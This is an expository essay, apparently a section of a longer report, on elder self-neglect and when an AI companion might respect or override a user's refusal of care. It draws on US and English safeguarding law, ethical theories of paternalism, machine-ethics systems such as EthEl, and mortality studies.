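Each state must also publish procedures for receiving, screening and prioritising reports. Under the rule, people must have at least two ways of reporting at any hour, one of them online, as SDAHO's *Final rule to establish first ever regulations for adult protective services* (2024), a summary for South Dakota's healthcare organisations, explains. Screeners then sort the reports they accept into at least two levels:

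- **Immediate risk.** Someone should see the adult in person no later than 24 hours after APS receives the report. The Administration for Community Living counts a case as immediate if it is life-threatening or likely to cause irreparable harm or a significant loss of income, assets or resources.
- **Other risk.** APS should respond within seven calendar days of receiving the report.

In the summary from APS TARC, the federal resource centre for these programmes, the 24 hours start when a report is screened, but in the regulation they start when it is received. A programme that took two days to screen a report could therefore meet the summary's deadline and miss the regulation's. The regulation also uses the weaker "should" rather than "must".

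The rule took effect on 7 June 2024 (Administration for Community Living, *Adult Protective Services Functions and Grants Programs*, 2024) and still stands. In November 2026, *Many elder abuse cases go unreported in Michigan* (Gonzalez, 2026) still gave 2028 as the deadline for states to comply. Doug Chalgian, a Michigan lawyer whom Gonzalez interviewed, said that APS cannot investigate every case and deals mostly with the worst. If so, a report that Mrs Hallam is eating a little less each week may not be investigated, at least until she is visibly ill.

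### When a person with capacity refuses

At first contact, APS workers must tell the adult about any right under state law to refuse to talk or refuse services. If Mrs Hallam has capacity and tells them to go away, they will usually leave her a number, offer help again and eventually close the case. English practice is similar, although many boards discourage agencies from closing a case alone. Of the documents Orr reviewed, 34 advised staff on handling refusals, such as by keeping the case open or making sure the person knows how to get help later. Another 31 did not discuss how to respond.

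Birmingham's guidance suggests that people may refuse help because it doesn't meet their needs. Mrs Hallam has turned down everything offered so far. She might accept a visit from a pharmacist, but staff would have no reason to suggest one if they had recorded only "declined support".

In England, professionals may share a person's confidential information without consent if the law requires it, if the person lacks capacity and sharing would be in their best interests, or if the public interest outweighs their privacy. The clearest example of such a public interest is danger to other people, as when a fire in a hoarder's flat could spread through the block. When only the patient is at risk, the General Medical Council's *Confidentiality* (2017) says doctors should usually accept the refusal of an adult with capacity to let information be shared, even if it leaves the patient in danger of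 death.

The Data Protection Act 2018 sets a further limit. It lets an organisation use health information without consent to protect an adult at risk if the adult cannot give consent, if the organisation cannot reasonably be expected to obtain it, or if asking would undermine the protection. A refusal from someone able to consent doesn't fit easily under any of these conditions. Most boards' documents give staff only general principles on sharing. Orr identified Bexley's as a rare example that includes a decision aid for sharing without consent.

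US federal privacy rules let doctors report neglect to APS without the patient's agreement if state law requires the report. If state law only permits it, doctors generally need to believe that reporting is necessary to prevent serious harm. A doctor in Texas could be obliged to report Mrs Hallam in version A, while a doctor in England should normally respect her wish to keep the matter private.

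English safeguarding boards can also demand information under section 45 of the Care Act. A person or organisation likely to hold information relevant to a board's work must hand it over on request if it concerns their own activities or someone they deal with. This seems to cover a company whose AI companion talks to Mrs Hallam every evening. But the duty applies only when the board asks, so section 45 doesn't authorise the company to volunteer her conversations.

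### When the person cannot decide

Once an assessor finds that Mrs Hallam cannot make a particular decision, her refusal is no longer final. In England, carers and clinicians can then act in her best interests and take serious disputes to the Court of Protection. The court can make the decision itself or appoint a deputy to make welfare decisions for her. Her wishes still count, as AC's did in the hoarding case.

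In the United States, the more drastic step is guardianship, in which a state court appoints someone to make some or all of an adult's decisions. *Self-Neglect: One Pathway to Surrogate Decision-Making* (Ramsey-Klawsnik and Burnett, 2020) reports a national survey of Adult Protective Services (APS) programmes, in which 92% had provisions for seeking guardianship of people who neglect themselves. In 25% of programmes, staff served as court-appointed guardians.

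The 92% includes every programme with such provisions, however rarely it uses them. The 25% is more troubling, because an agency that investigates a woman, asks a court to restrict her rights and then takes charge of her decisions has little reason to question its first judgment. Ramsey-Klawsnik and Burnett also warn that some people who gain this authority are opportunists. The federal rule addresses part of the problem by requiring policies on conflicts of interest, a preference for less restrictive alternatives and, as SDAHO notes, stronger protections for clients at risk of guardianship. For Mrs Hallam, a weekly pill organiser and a visiting nurse would be less restrictive.

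### When judges protect adults who can decide

The Mental Capacity Act gives nobody power over adults who can make their own decisions. But the High Court in England and Wales has kept an older power, the inherent jurisdiction, for cases that legislation doesn't cover. In *Re SA* (2005), Mr Justice Munby held that the court can use it to protect a vulnerable adult who has capacity but is being confined, coerced or unduly influenced, or cannot choose freely for some other reason. His examples of other reasons include illness, fatigue, depression and pain. The Court of Appeal confirmed in 2012 that the power had survived the Act. A judge may use it only as far as is necessary and proportionate.

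Hayden (2019), in *Southend-On-Sea Borough Council v Meyers*, applied it to Douglas Meyers, a decorated naval veteran of nearly 98 who was blind and diabetic. Mr Meyers shared his bungalow with a son who used drugs and frightened carers away. One agency agreed to return only after the council bought its staff personal safety devices, then withdrew again after 16 days. Mr Meyers refused other offers of help. In June 2018, a different judge declared that the council had done everything the law required. The council continued paying for a daily meal.

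That September he rang the council's emergency line 15 times in one day. Staff found him without a mattress, heating or hot water. He was dehydrated, had not eaten for two days and was hallucinating from an infection. It still took a social worker five hours to persuade him to go to a care home.

Mr Meyers recovered and asked to go home to his son. He told the court that he had promised his late wife he would look after their son, and that he had fought in the war for the freedom to choose. Hayden found that Mr Meyers had capacity to decide where and with whom to live, and a psychiatrist's evidence supported this. A social worker who had once suspected the son of coercing Mr Meyers was certain that he no longer was.

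Hayden intervened anyway. He had seen no evidence that the son forced his father to do anything, but he thought the son's influence was "insidious and pervasive" and kept Mr Meyers from making "a truly informed decision". The argument rested partly on a contradiction between Mr Meyers's strong wish to reach 100 and his statement that he would rather die because of his son than live without him.

An interim order in December had required Mr Meyers to live in a care home. The final order barred him from living with his son but let him return to the bungalow, with care, once the son was out. Hayden held that this limited Mr Meyers's choices without depriving him of his liberty. Barristers for both sides disagreed with that ruling, because the son was still in the bungalow and Mr Meyers had nowhere else to go. Mr Meyers's own barrister suggested orders against the son instead. Hayden told the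 council to investigate whether it could have the son removed, and refused to declare that the council had met its duties. The council was still responsible for Mr Meyers despite his repeated refusals.

The interim order also drew criticism. The Court of Appeal had refused permission to challenge it, citing the emergency and evidence that Mr Meyers might be of "unsound mind", the human rights ground for detaining someone. Pugh (2019) argued in *Emergencies and Equivocality Under the Inherent Jurisdiction* that this decision was flawed. By February, Hayden had concluded that Mr Meyers was plainly not of unsound mind. Mr Meyers, who had capacity, had by then spent about ten weeks living where a court told him to. The barrister Bethan Harris said in Garden Court Chambers' *High Court's inherent jurisdiction for the protection of vulnerable adults* (2019) that the case highlighted how wide and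 largely unfettered the power is.

The reasoning in the final judgment is also hard to limit to this case. Many people put themselves in danger out of love or duty, and a judge who treats devotion as a barrier to free choice could overrule a lot of them. Hayden could point to a near-fatal outcome and to a son who, by Mr Meyers's own account, had poured a bucket of water over him and broken his bed. But those facts are better evidence that the choice was dangerous than that somebody else had made it for him.

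Seven months later, the High Court took a narrower approach in *London Borough of Croydon v KR & Anor* (Lieven, 2019). The council had asked for orders separating a husband and wife because of the husband's vulnerability. Mrs Justice Lieven found that he was not sufficiently under his wife's influence to justify them. According to 39 Essex Chambers, she called *Meyers* "a truly exceptional case" because the council there had tried everything else first. She also held that physical disability and complicated family relationships are not enough by themselves.

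On that approach, a council would have little chance of getting an order against Mrs Hallam in version A, because she lives alone and nobody is pressing her to skip her tablets. It might rely on Munby's mention of depression and pain, but it would need evidence beyond her refusal that one of them was preventing a free choice. Munby also wrote that when a close relative appeals to affection or duty, very little pressure may be enough to overbear a vulnerable person. A companion that told Mrs Hallam it would be hurt if she skipped her tablets would be using much the same kind of pressure.

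### Triggers, duties and powers

The rows on APS response times give the federal standard that states must meet by May 2028.

| Trigger | Required action | Power to compel |
|---|---|---|
| England: an adult appears to need care and support | The council assesses their needs | None. The adult can refuse the assessment unless they lack capacity or are at risk of abuse or neglect, and can still refuse care if they have capacity |
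| England: reasonable cause to suspect all three section 42 conditions | The council enquires and decides whether anyone should act | No right to enter the home, remove the person or impose care |
| England: the adult lacks capacity for the decision | Those responsible act in the adult's best interests, with the least restriction | The Court of Protection can order access, care or a move |
| England: an adult with a suspected mental disorder lives alone and cannot care for themselves | An approved professional considers applying for a warrant | With a warrant, police may force entry and take the adult to a place of safety |
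| England: immediate danger to life or limb | Emergency services respond | Police may enter without a warrant |
| England: an adult with capacity cannot choose freely | The council considers applying to the High Court | The court may grant necessary and proportionate injunctions |
| US: APS accepts a report of immediate risk | A worker sees the adult in person within 24 hours of the report | None from the report alone. State law may allow a court order |
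| US: APS accepts a report of other risk | APS responds within seven calendar days of the report | None from the report alone. The adult may refuse services where state law gives that right |
| US: the adult lacks capacity and lesser measures fail | APS or another party may ask a court for guardianship | A guardian can make the decisions that the court assigns |

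## Ethical arguments about refusal, and decision rules proposed for machines

In version A, nobody can legally force Mrs Hallam to take her tablets. But there is little law on how often her companion may raise the subject, how hard it may press, or whether she could give binding consent in advance to a call to her son. Philosophers have argued about the limits of unwanted help since the nineteenth century. More recently, some have worked with engineers to write those limits as rules a machine can follow.

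### Mill, Feinberg and voluntary choices

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may use force on an adult only to prevent harm to other people, never just for the adult's own good. His first main reason was that people know their own circumstances and feelings far better than outsiders do, so outsiders who interfere will often get it wrong. His second was that people develop judgement by making choices, so they lose a chance to develop it when others choose for them, even if the others choose well.

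Mill's best-known exception concerns a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may seize him and turn him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, the passer-by may warn him but not stop him, unless he is a child, delirious or too agitated to think.

Mill also allowed people to reason with, persuade and even entreat an adult, so a companion could urge Mrs Hallam to ring the pharmacist without breaking the principle. But unlike a friend, who eventually goes home, a companion can plead every evening for a year with a woman who has nobody else to talk to, and she may give in just to keep the evenings pleasant. The principle is also a poor guide to whether to call her son, because a call doesn't force her to do anything but does reveal what she said in confidence.

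Joel Feinberg developed Mill's exception into a general test in *Harm to Self* (1986). He distinguished hard paternalism, which overrides a voluntary choice for the person's own good, from soft paternalism, which interferes only if the choice is substantially involuntary, or for as long as it takes to find out whether it is. A fully voluntary choice is competent, informed, and free of coercion, manipulation, and distortion by such things as drugs, exhaustion or severe pain. Few real choices meet that standard, so Feinberg asked whether a choice was voluntary enough, and required a higher degree of voluntariness when the harm was graver or harder to reverse. This is similar to the sliding standard of capacity.

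Feinberg describes a patient who asks for a drug that the doctor considers harmful. If the patient thinks it is harmless, the request rests on a factual mistake. If the patient wants to be harmed, the doctor has reason to suspect a disturbed mind and to look further. But if the patient knows about the harm and thinks the pleasure is worth it, Feinberg sees no reason to call the choice involuntary.

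Mrs Hallam in version A is close to that last patient. A companion that followed Feinberg would make sure she knew that another treatment might not make her sick, ask whether she was in pain or feeling low, and then accept her answer.

The weakness of soft paternalism is that a worried observer can always think of one more thing to check. Feinberg allows interference only while the question is open, so a companion needs a specific question and a way to tell when it has been answered. Repeating a question she has already answered puts pressure on her. In Version B, the check may require a visit, and arranging one against her wishes would intrude on the privacy that the check was supposed to respect.

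Sarah Conly defends hard paternalism in *Against Autonomy* (2013). She argues that people predictably choose poor means to their own ends, for instance by giving too little weight to distant harm, and that governments may therefore remove options such as cigarettes when doing so does more good than harm. By this reasoning, Mrs Hallam may be choosing badly, because she wants to enjoy her evenings and going blind would spoil them. But Conly's argument works best for public rules based on evidence about large populations. The benefits of controlling blood sugar tightly take years to arrive, so a woman of 79 may have less to lose by refusing than a woman of 50. A companion that doesn't know Mrs Hallam's prognosis can't show that refusing is a poor means to her own ends.

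### Relational autonomy

Feinberg's list of things that spoil a choice consists mostly of events and conditions an observer could identify. Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar's collection *Relational Autonomy* (2000) draws attention to influences that are harder to see. The relational view holds that people acquire and keep the ability to run their own lives through relationships with others, and that isolation, shame or contempt can weaken that ability. Paul Benson argued in *Free Agency and Self-Worth* (1994) that someone who has lost all sense of being worthy to answer for their own conduct acts less than freely, even if they reason well.

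Mrs Hallam might turn down meal deliveries because she would hate the driver to see her kitchen, or because she thinks nobody should go to trouble over a woman of her age. She could refuse for either reason and still pass every part of a capacity test. In *A Softwaremodule for an Ethical Elder Care Robot*, Misselhorn (2019) gives a similar example of older people who feel useless to society and so think they don't deserve treatment. Philosophers call such wishes adaptive preferences because people have adapted them to bad circumstances.

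The problem is that everyone's wishes are shaped by their past. If isolation and shame make a refusal unfree, a professional can find one or the other in almost any lonely person who refuses. John Christman warned in 2004 that some relational theories deny autonomy to people who have thought about their way of life and embraced it, and so expose them to paternalism. The judgment about Douglas Meyers, the naval veteran, shows this danger, because the judge treated his devotion to his son as an obstacle to free choice.

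Defenders of relational autonomy can answer that discovering shame behind a refusal is a reason to reduce the shame but doesn't permit overruling the person. Misselhorn likewise rejects letting experts decide for older people, and recommends discussing distorted preferences with the older people themselves in interviews or focus groups.

This answer is persuasive if whoever suspects such an influence names it and tests it. If the companion thinks Mrs Hallam is ashamed of her kitchen, it can suggest that the driver leave the bag at the front door. If she accepts, the companion has removed a real obstacle. If she refuses that too, it has less reason to think shame explains her refusal. A theory that could not count any answer she gave as free would be useless for deciding what to do.

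She also has a relationship with the companion, and she may make her promises in version B partly out of politeness to it. Anyone who examines her son's influence on her choices should also examine the companion's.

### Agreeing in advance

Suppose Mrs Hallam, while she is well in January, asks the companion to ring her son if she ever stops eating properly. If she stops in June and it rings him, it is following her instruction. OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature similarly relies on a choice the user makes in advance. Her advance consent answers the objection that the call breaches confidentiality far better than the argument that the call is for her own good.

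But somebody still has to judge whether she has stopped eating properly. If she ticked the box during set-up only to get to the first conversation, it is weak evidence of what she wanted. She may also have quarrelled with her son since then, or she might tell the companion in June not to ring.

If she still has capacity, she can ordinarily change her mind. Under the Mental Capacity Act, for example, a person with capacity can withdraw an advance refusal of treatment at any time. In version B, though, she may know that she puts things off and ask the companion to ring after five missed days even if she objects at the time. Philosophers call this a Ulysses contract, after the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast and ignore his later orders.

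The argument for honouring the plan she made in January is that it sensibly allowed for a weakness she knew she had. The argument against is that she can also make decisions in June, and may have learned something since January, such as how angry her son gets about the tablets. A short delay before a cancellation takes effect would be a reasonable compromise. It would protect her plan from a moment's irritation and still let her abandon it.

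In version C she can no longer make the decision. Ronald Dworkin and Rebecca Dresser disagree about how much her earlier wishes should count in that case. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Dworkin discusses Margo, a real patient with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student had found remarkably happy. She skipped around in her mystery novels, painted the same picture repeatedly and loved peanut butter sandwiches. Dworkin imagined that she had once signed a document refusing treatment for any life-threatening illness if she developed dementia.

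Dworkin thought that respecting Margo's autonomy meant following the document. She still had experiential interests, such as enjoying her sandwiches, but she also had critical interests in her life as a whole going the way she believed it should. Only her earlier self could form a view about those, and that view still held because she had never withdrawn it while she was able to.

Dresser replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that many people care less about giving their lives a coherent shape than Dworkin supposed. People who sign advance directives know little about what dementia will be like for them, and cannot reconsider once they find out. Dresser would protect the contented woman now in front of the doctor. Agnieszka Jaworska took a middle position in *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999), arguing that many people with Alzheimer's still value things as well as enjoy them, so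 their present values deserve respect even if they need help to act on them.

The dispute has limited bearing on what a companion should do. If Mrs Hallam chose her son as a contact in January but is now confused and objects to a call, Dworkin's argument supports ringing him. Dresser's probably does too, because the call could bring her food and a doctor. The two arguments would conflict if she had instructed the companion never to tell her son anything and were now hungry and frightened. Dworkin's would give great weight to the old instruction, while Dresser's would put her present distress first.

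Clinicians partly combine the two approaches. According to Baylor College of Medicine (2026), a person deciding for a patient should rely on reliable information about the patient's beliefs, values and preferences, or decide in the patient's best interests if that information is missing. A dated record of a conversation in which Mrs Hallam explained why she chose her son and what she wanted him to know would therefore be more useful than a ticked box.

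### EthEl, a program that decides when to tell a nurse

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, tried to turn this kind of reasoning into software. *ETHEL* (Anderson and Anderson, 2008) describes a prototype that reminded an older person to take medicine and, if the person refused, decided whether to notify an overseer such as a nurse or relative. They later installed a version in a Nao, a small humanoid robot.

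The program weighed three duties from medical ethics, which were to prevent harm, to do good and to respect the patient's autonomy. Each is a prima facie duty, which is binding unless another duty outweighs it. Each possible action had a score for each duty, positive if the action satisfied the duty and negative if it violated it.

The scores changed over time. A doctor entered how much harm a missed dose could do and how soon. *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* (Lucas and Comstock, 2015) gives an example in which an early reminder scores 0 for harm, 0 for benefit and −1 for autonomy, because it mildly bothers a patient who is in no danger yet. Hours later, the same reminder scores 2, 2 and −1.

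To find a rule for weighing the duties, the Andersons had a learning program search for the most general one that fitted the cases on which ethicists agreed. According to Lucas and Comstock, ethicists agreed on the right action in four of the 18 possible cases, and each of the four had a mirror image. An early result, close to Feinberg's soft paternalism, was that a health worker should challenge a patient's decision if it is not fully autonomous and there is either any violation of the duty to prevent harm or a severe violation of the duty to do good.

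In *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, Anderson and Anderson use numbers to work through a later decision. A patient is refusing medicine, and the robot must either notify the overseer or stay silent.

| Duty | Notify | Stay silent | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Prevent harm | +1 | −1 | +2 |
| Respect autonomy | −1 | +1 | −2 |

The program subtracts the score for silence from the score for notifying, one duty at a time, and compares the differences with thresholds. In the rule that it learned for medication reminders, notifying is preferable if any of these conditions holds:

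- the difference for preventing harm is at least 1;
- the difference for doing good is at least 3;
- the differences are at least −1 for harm, −3 for good and −1 for autonomy.

Here the difference for harm is 2, so the first condition holds and the robot notifies the overseer. The loss of autonomy is as large as the scale allows, but it doesn't affect the decision because autonomy appears only in the last condition.

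The same paper describes a hypothetical robot, ETHEL, that works in an assisted living facility. A resident who is busy talking says he will take his medicine later, and ETHEL accepts this because little is at stake yet. A doctor has warned that he will soon be in great pain without the medicine, so ETHEL reminds him again at the critical time. When he ignores the robot, it explains the problem, gets no answer and tells a nurse.

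### What EthEl leaves out

Under the learned rule, Mrs Hallam's reasons would not matter. If missing her tablets were scored as a harm that notifying could prevent, the robot would report her in versions A, B and C. The early principle depended on whether the patient's decision was fully autonomous, and Lucas and Comstock took EthEl to be a system that would never override a fully autonomous patient. The learned rule, which came later, has no such protection.

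This is less alarming in an assisted living facility than it would be in Mrs Hallam's home, because the facility's nurse may already be responsible for a resident's medicines. Mrs Hallam's son isn't responsible for hers and may know nothing about them. In slides on a later Nao version, hosted by Internet2 (2017), warning the patient scores −1 for autonomy and notifying someone scores −2. This scoring rightly treats telling another person as the greater intrusion, but the score is the same whoever that person is.

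Misselhorn doubts that ethicists should supply the answers at all, since people reasonably disagree about ethics and the decision affects the patient, not the ethicist. The three duties are also too few, because they don't separate physical health from mental well-being or include privacy and dignity. The rule is also the same for every patient, although some may welcome close monitoring and others may resent it.

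The Andersons proposed to test their system by comparing its answers with an ethicist's. This test can show that the program has learned what ethicists think, but the program could pass while repeating a mistake that ethicists share. The Andersons do accept that views may change. *GENETH* describes their program for learning such rules, which are based on a consensus of ethicists that is open to revision.

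Misselhorn instead proposes a robot that asks each user to choose between options in imagined situations, and uses the answers to build a profile of how much they value health, privacy and independence. The robot keeps adjusting the profile as the user judges its decisions. The initial questions resemble consent in advance and seem a clear improvement. The continual adjustment is riskier for someone who neglects their own health. If Mrs Hallam rates the robot poorly whenever it mentions her tablets, the profile may record that she values independence when she only wants to avoid an awkward subject.

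Lucas and Comstock describe a future system called HedonMed, which would choose actions expected to produce enough welfare overall. Autonomy would count only because people are usually happier when they feel in control. On rare occasions, HedonMed would therefore override a fully autonomous patient, which is hard paternalism. Lucas and Comstock argue that it could calculate more accurately and impartially than a person if it had all the necessary information about the patient's body and mind. A companion that has heard that its user ate toast for supper four times has far less information than that. Lucas and Comstock concede that the technology does not exist and propose using rules of thumb until it does.

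Another approach is to govern some actions by fixed rules instead of weighing them. Bioethics Today's *The Promises and Challenges for Ethical Carebots* describes a method that uses formal logic to sort a robot's actions into obligatory, permissible and prohibited ones. A designer could then prohibit calls to relatives without the user's consent, and no score for harm could outweigh the prohibition. The designer would also have to write the exceptions in advance, or the robot might not call anyone if the user collapsed.

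### Robots that keep the user's secrets

In *Robot carers, ethics, and older people* (2014), Tom Sorell and Heather Draper set out an ethical framework for a European project that was adapting a robot called Care-O-bot to live with frail, isolated older people. Its six values are autonomy, independence, enablement, safety, privacy and social connectedness. When these values conflict, the framework normally puts autonomy first, even ahead of safety, which is almost the opposite of EthEl's result.

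Their main argument is that older people are still adults. Others let a middle-aged person take risks, keep secrets and see unsuitable friends. Anyone who wants to treat an older person differently has to point to something about age that makes that person less able to run their own life, and stiff joints or ordinary forgetfulness are not enough. If a woman would rather be bruised for a week than use a walking frame, the robot should let her get up without it, and she should be able to switch off its prompts.

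One proposal for medicines is that a sensor should alert the user, rather than a distant carer, to missed tablets and leave the user free to take them or not. Under the same proposal, a robot should not normally report information about users to outsiders without permission. If a bath overflows, the robot can turn off the water and then ask the user what to do. Asking an outsider for instructions would undermine the user's autonomy unless the user was incapacitated.

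They make exceptions for serious danger. A robot should refuse to drop someone from a balcony, because it can't normally tell whether the person is competent to make that request. There may also be occasions when it should report a fall against the person's wishes. In rehabilitation, where a machine may need to coax or even push the user, they think the right course may depend on what the person agreed to when the device came into the home.

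Sorell and Draper respond to the objection that all this is unfair to the relatives who have to cope with the results. They say carers may have some right to information, or even a veto, but must make the case for it. That seems right for version A, since worry alone doesn't entitle Mrs Hallam's son to a daily report.

The framework fits the other versions less well. Sorell and Draper assumed users with nearly intact cognition, but a companion may stay with someone long after their cognition has declined. They also distinguish tolerable harm from major harm, which is easier with falls than with tablets. Missing most of her doses for years could lead to the loss of a foot, but a companion that judged each evening separately would never reach the threshold for major harm, because missing one dose is usually a minor matter.

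### Loyalty as a legal and design standard

Two proposals from 2026 concern conversational AI in general and the possible commercial incentives for it to keep users pleased. Erickson (2026) argues in *Who Does Your AI Work For?* that an AI system designed to seem like an attentive, knowledgeable adviser should act as a fiduciary. A fiduciary is someone, such as a lawyer or doctor, who must put a client's interests before their own because the client depends on them and can't easily check their work. The duty could fall on the companies that build and run the system.

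A fiduciary companion would have to put Mrs Hallam's well-being before engagement, so it could not drop the subject of her tablets just because she talks for longer when it does. It would also have to disclose conflicts of interest, challenge her gently when necessary, and keep her information private. Erickson would allow disclosure to third parties only with the user's explicit permission, except in extraordinary circumstances such as criminal investigations.

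The paternalism objection is that a system bound to serve people's best interests will stop doing what they ask. Erickson gives the example of a user who wants advice on the best vape, and answers that a fiduciary acts as an adviser, not a moral authority. It could therefore warn about vaping and still give the information, while refusing egregious requests. In harder cases, Erickson would consider whether the harm is sudden or chronic, how severe and likely it is, and whether it affects others.

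Those considerations conflict in cases of self-neglect, which is often slow and severe and may harm nobody else. Erickson leaves such cases to careful judgement in context. The proposal therefore strongly supports raising the subject but only weakly supports telling her son. Doctors are also fiduciaries, and their confidentiality rules impose much the same limit.

Lina Khan and David Pozen argued in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019) that a company can hardly be loyal to users if its profits depend on exploiting their attention and data, particularly since its directors already owe duties to the company and its shareholders. Erickson admits that honest advice could reduce engagement in the short run, but expects it to build trust over time. That may be true if customers can recognise good advice, but Mrs Hallam already likes her companion and might like a more demanding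 one less.

### Training for long-term well-being

The other proposal would change the reward, the score that training pushes a model to raise. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want every provider of large language models to let users choose a mode that aims for their long-term well-being instead of their approval of the next reply. (Ashton Anderson, the first author, did not co-write the EthEl work.) The mode would succeed if, days or weeks later, users had less regret or had made steady progress towards their goals.

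Effects on a user's well-being are slow to appear and hard to trace to a particular reply. The remedy that takes the least work is to score replies for features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as supporting someone emotionally without endorsing everything they say. A developer could also train a model to predict from part of a conversation how the user will fare. The method that takes the most work is to follow up with users and train on whole conversations that ended well or badly.

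Users could choose between a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them and a coach that challenges them. The coach might begin with a nudge, then openly challenge the user, and suggest outside support if the stakes were high. It would also watch for patterns across conversations, and could point one out before pressing harder. Tracking patterns this way suits version B well, because no single reply reveals the pattern of nine promises and a full box.

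The objection is that somebody has to decide what well-being is, and a coach that enforces that decision may become coercive. Anderson and colleagues reply that users would choose the role, hear a brief reason for any challenge, and remain free to overrule the model or leave the mode. They admit that some paternalism would remain, since defaults, labels and screen design can still steer people, and they want audits of those choices too.

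Freedom to leave is a good answer for version A. The coach can remind Mrs Hallam that she wants to enjoy her evenings, explain how losing her sight would affect them, and accept her decision. But in version B she could switch to the concierge the first evening the coach annoyed her, just when the challenge might have begun to work. In version C she may not understand the choice of modes.

The choice of measure matters as much as the choice of mode. One suggested measure is an established scale that asks people how satisfied they are with their lives. Mrs Hallam might give high marks all year while her feet got worse, so her answers would train a model to treat its evenings with her as going well. Follow-up surveys also miss anyone who has become too ill to reply. A developer who left them out of the training data would be training the model mainly on users who had come to less harm.

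## Cohort studies and trials of self-neglect and its treatment

How hard anyone should press Mrs Hallam about her tablets depends partly on how much danger she is in and whether the available help works. The evidence about the danger is much better than the evidence about the help. Researchers have followed thousands of older Americans for years and compared deaths among those who neglected themselves with deaths among the rest. Only a few trials have tested help for self-neglect, and most of them enrolled people who were willing to accept it.

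### Deaths in New Haven and Chicago

In *The Mortality of Elder Mistreatment* (1998), Lachs, Williams and colleagues linked a cohort of 2,812 people over 65, who were living at home in New Haven, Connecticut, in 1982, to the state's protective services records. Over the first nine years, protective services verified allegations about 176 of these people, and 128 of the cases were self-neglect.

Thirteen years after the study began, 17% of the people seen for self-neglect were still alive, compared with 9% of those whom someone else had abused, neglected or exploited, and 40% of those whom protective services had not investigated.

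People who neglect themselves are often ill already, so some would have died early anyway. The researchers adjusted for dementia, depression, chronic disease, difficulty with everyday tasks and socioeconomic status, according to the National Institute on Aging (1998), which funded the study. After adjustment, the risk of dying for people seen for self-neglect was still 1.7 times that of people with no report. For people mistreated by others the ratio was 3.1, although none of them died directly of an injury.

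The raw survival figures probably understate the gap. Anyone whom protective services first saw in 1990 must have survived from 1982 until then, so counting from 1982 makes the self-neglect group's survival look better than it was. The comparison group also included people whose self-neglect nobody had reported.

In *Elder Self-neglect and Abuse and Mortality Risk in a Community-Dwelling Population* (2009), Dong, Simon and colleagues followed a larger group of 9,318 older people in Chicago, 1,544 of whom had been reported to social services for self-neglect. In the year after a report, these people died at about 5.8 times the rate of people who had not been reported, after adjusting for differences in health and circumstances. After the first year the ratio fell to about 1.9, close to the New Haven figure.

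The extra deaths in Chicago were not confined to people with poor cognition or poor physical function. This may be because ordinary tests of memory and thinking miss the difficulties that matter most. *Development of a Conceptual Framework for Severe Self-Neglect* (Pickens, Daniel and colleagues, 2021) describes a comparison of 100 older people who neglected themselves with 100 similar people from the community. Those who neglected themselves were more likely to fail a practical test of everyday living skills, even when they scored normally on a standard cognitive test. In other research the paper reviews, declining executive function independently predicted self-neglect, while general cognition and memory for events did not.

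A companion therefore can't infer from a lucid conversation that Mrs Hallam is safe.

### Why estimates run from twofold to fifteenfold

Pickens and colleagues (2021) list four estimates of how much self-neglect raises mortality: about twofold, two-and-a-half-fold, sixfold and fifteenfold. They cite one source for the two highest and don't explain how those comparisons differ. The sixfold estimate matches the Chicago result for the first year.

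Much of the spread in death rates could come from when researchers start and stop counting. A study that follows people for a year after a report covers the period when they are at their worst, while one that follows them for a decade includes many calmer years. A group limited to the most serious confirmed cases will also have a higher death rate than one that includes every report.

The table shows how much the choice of ratio could matter to a woman of Mrs Hallam's age, using an illustrative 4% chance that she would otherwise die within a year.

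| Estimate | Ratio of death rates | Chance of dying within a year |
|---|---:|---:|
| New Haven, over the whole study | 1.7 | 7% |
| Chicago, after the first year | 1.9 | 7% |
| Chicago, first year after a report | 5.8 | 21% |
| Highest figure in the literature | 15 | 46% |

None of these figures applies directly to her, because nobody has reported her. A neighbour or a nurse usually makes a report after seeing something alarming, so the people they report are probably in more danger than the people they don't. A company would be misusing the sixfold figure if it cited it to justify ringing her son because she had eaten toast for supper all week.

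Illness could also produce a large ratio even if self-neglect did no harm. Suppose that 40% of people who neglect themselves have a serious illness missing from the researchers' records, compared with 10% of other people. If 30% of those with the illness die within a year, and 5% of those without it, then 15% of the people who neglect themselves will die that year, compared with 7.5% of the others. Self-neglect will appear to double the risk of death, even though the illness explains the whole difference.

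An illness would need a much stronger link with self-neglect to explain a sixfold difference. Such a link may exist in the first year after a report. If a man with undiagnosed cancer becomes too weak to wash or cook, and a hospital reports him for self-neglect a month before he dies, the self-neglect was a sign of his cancer and contributed little to his death. This probably explains part of the drop from 5.8 to 1.9 after the first year, since the people closest to death had already died.

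Researchers can also adjust for too much. If Mrs Hallam damages her kidneys by skipping her tablets for years, a researcher who adjusts for kidney disease will attribute her death to that disease and not to the missed tablets. *Self-neglect in older populations* (Dahl, Ross and Ong, 2018), a review for the World Health Organization's centre in Kobe, cites a similar uncertainty. Cognitive problems may lead people to neglect themselves, but poor self-care may also cause mental decline.

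Untreated illness is common. Pickens and colleagues (2021) describe 538 people whom Adult Protective Services had referred to a Houston medical team. Three-quarters did badly on a test of physical performance, and half had abnormal cognitive scores. Many had several illnesses, yet over 46% were taking no medicines.

The New Haven ratio of 1.7 and the later Chicago ratio of 1.9 are better estimates of long-term danger, though either could be too high or too low. The first-year figure is more useful for prediction. Whatever the cause, a person whose self-neglect has just become serious enough to report may die soon, so a doctor should see them quickly.

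### Hospital stays and later abuse

*Elder Self-Neglect and Hospitalization* (Dong, Simon and Evans, 2012) found that people in the same Chicago population who were reported for self-neglect went into hospital more often, even after adjustment for their health. Ramsey-Klawsnik and Burnett also list readmission, hospice care and nursing home use among the outcomes of self-neglect.

Hospital use is an ambiguous measure of harm. A woman who leaves a foot ulcer untreated until it needs surgery has been harmed, and her admission is evidence of that. But if she had avoided doctors for ten years before agreeing to go in, the admission may also be a major improvement in her care. A companion that persuaded people to seek care could therefore increase their hospital use in its first months.

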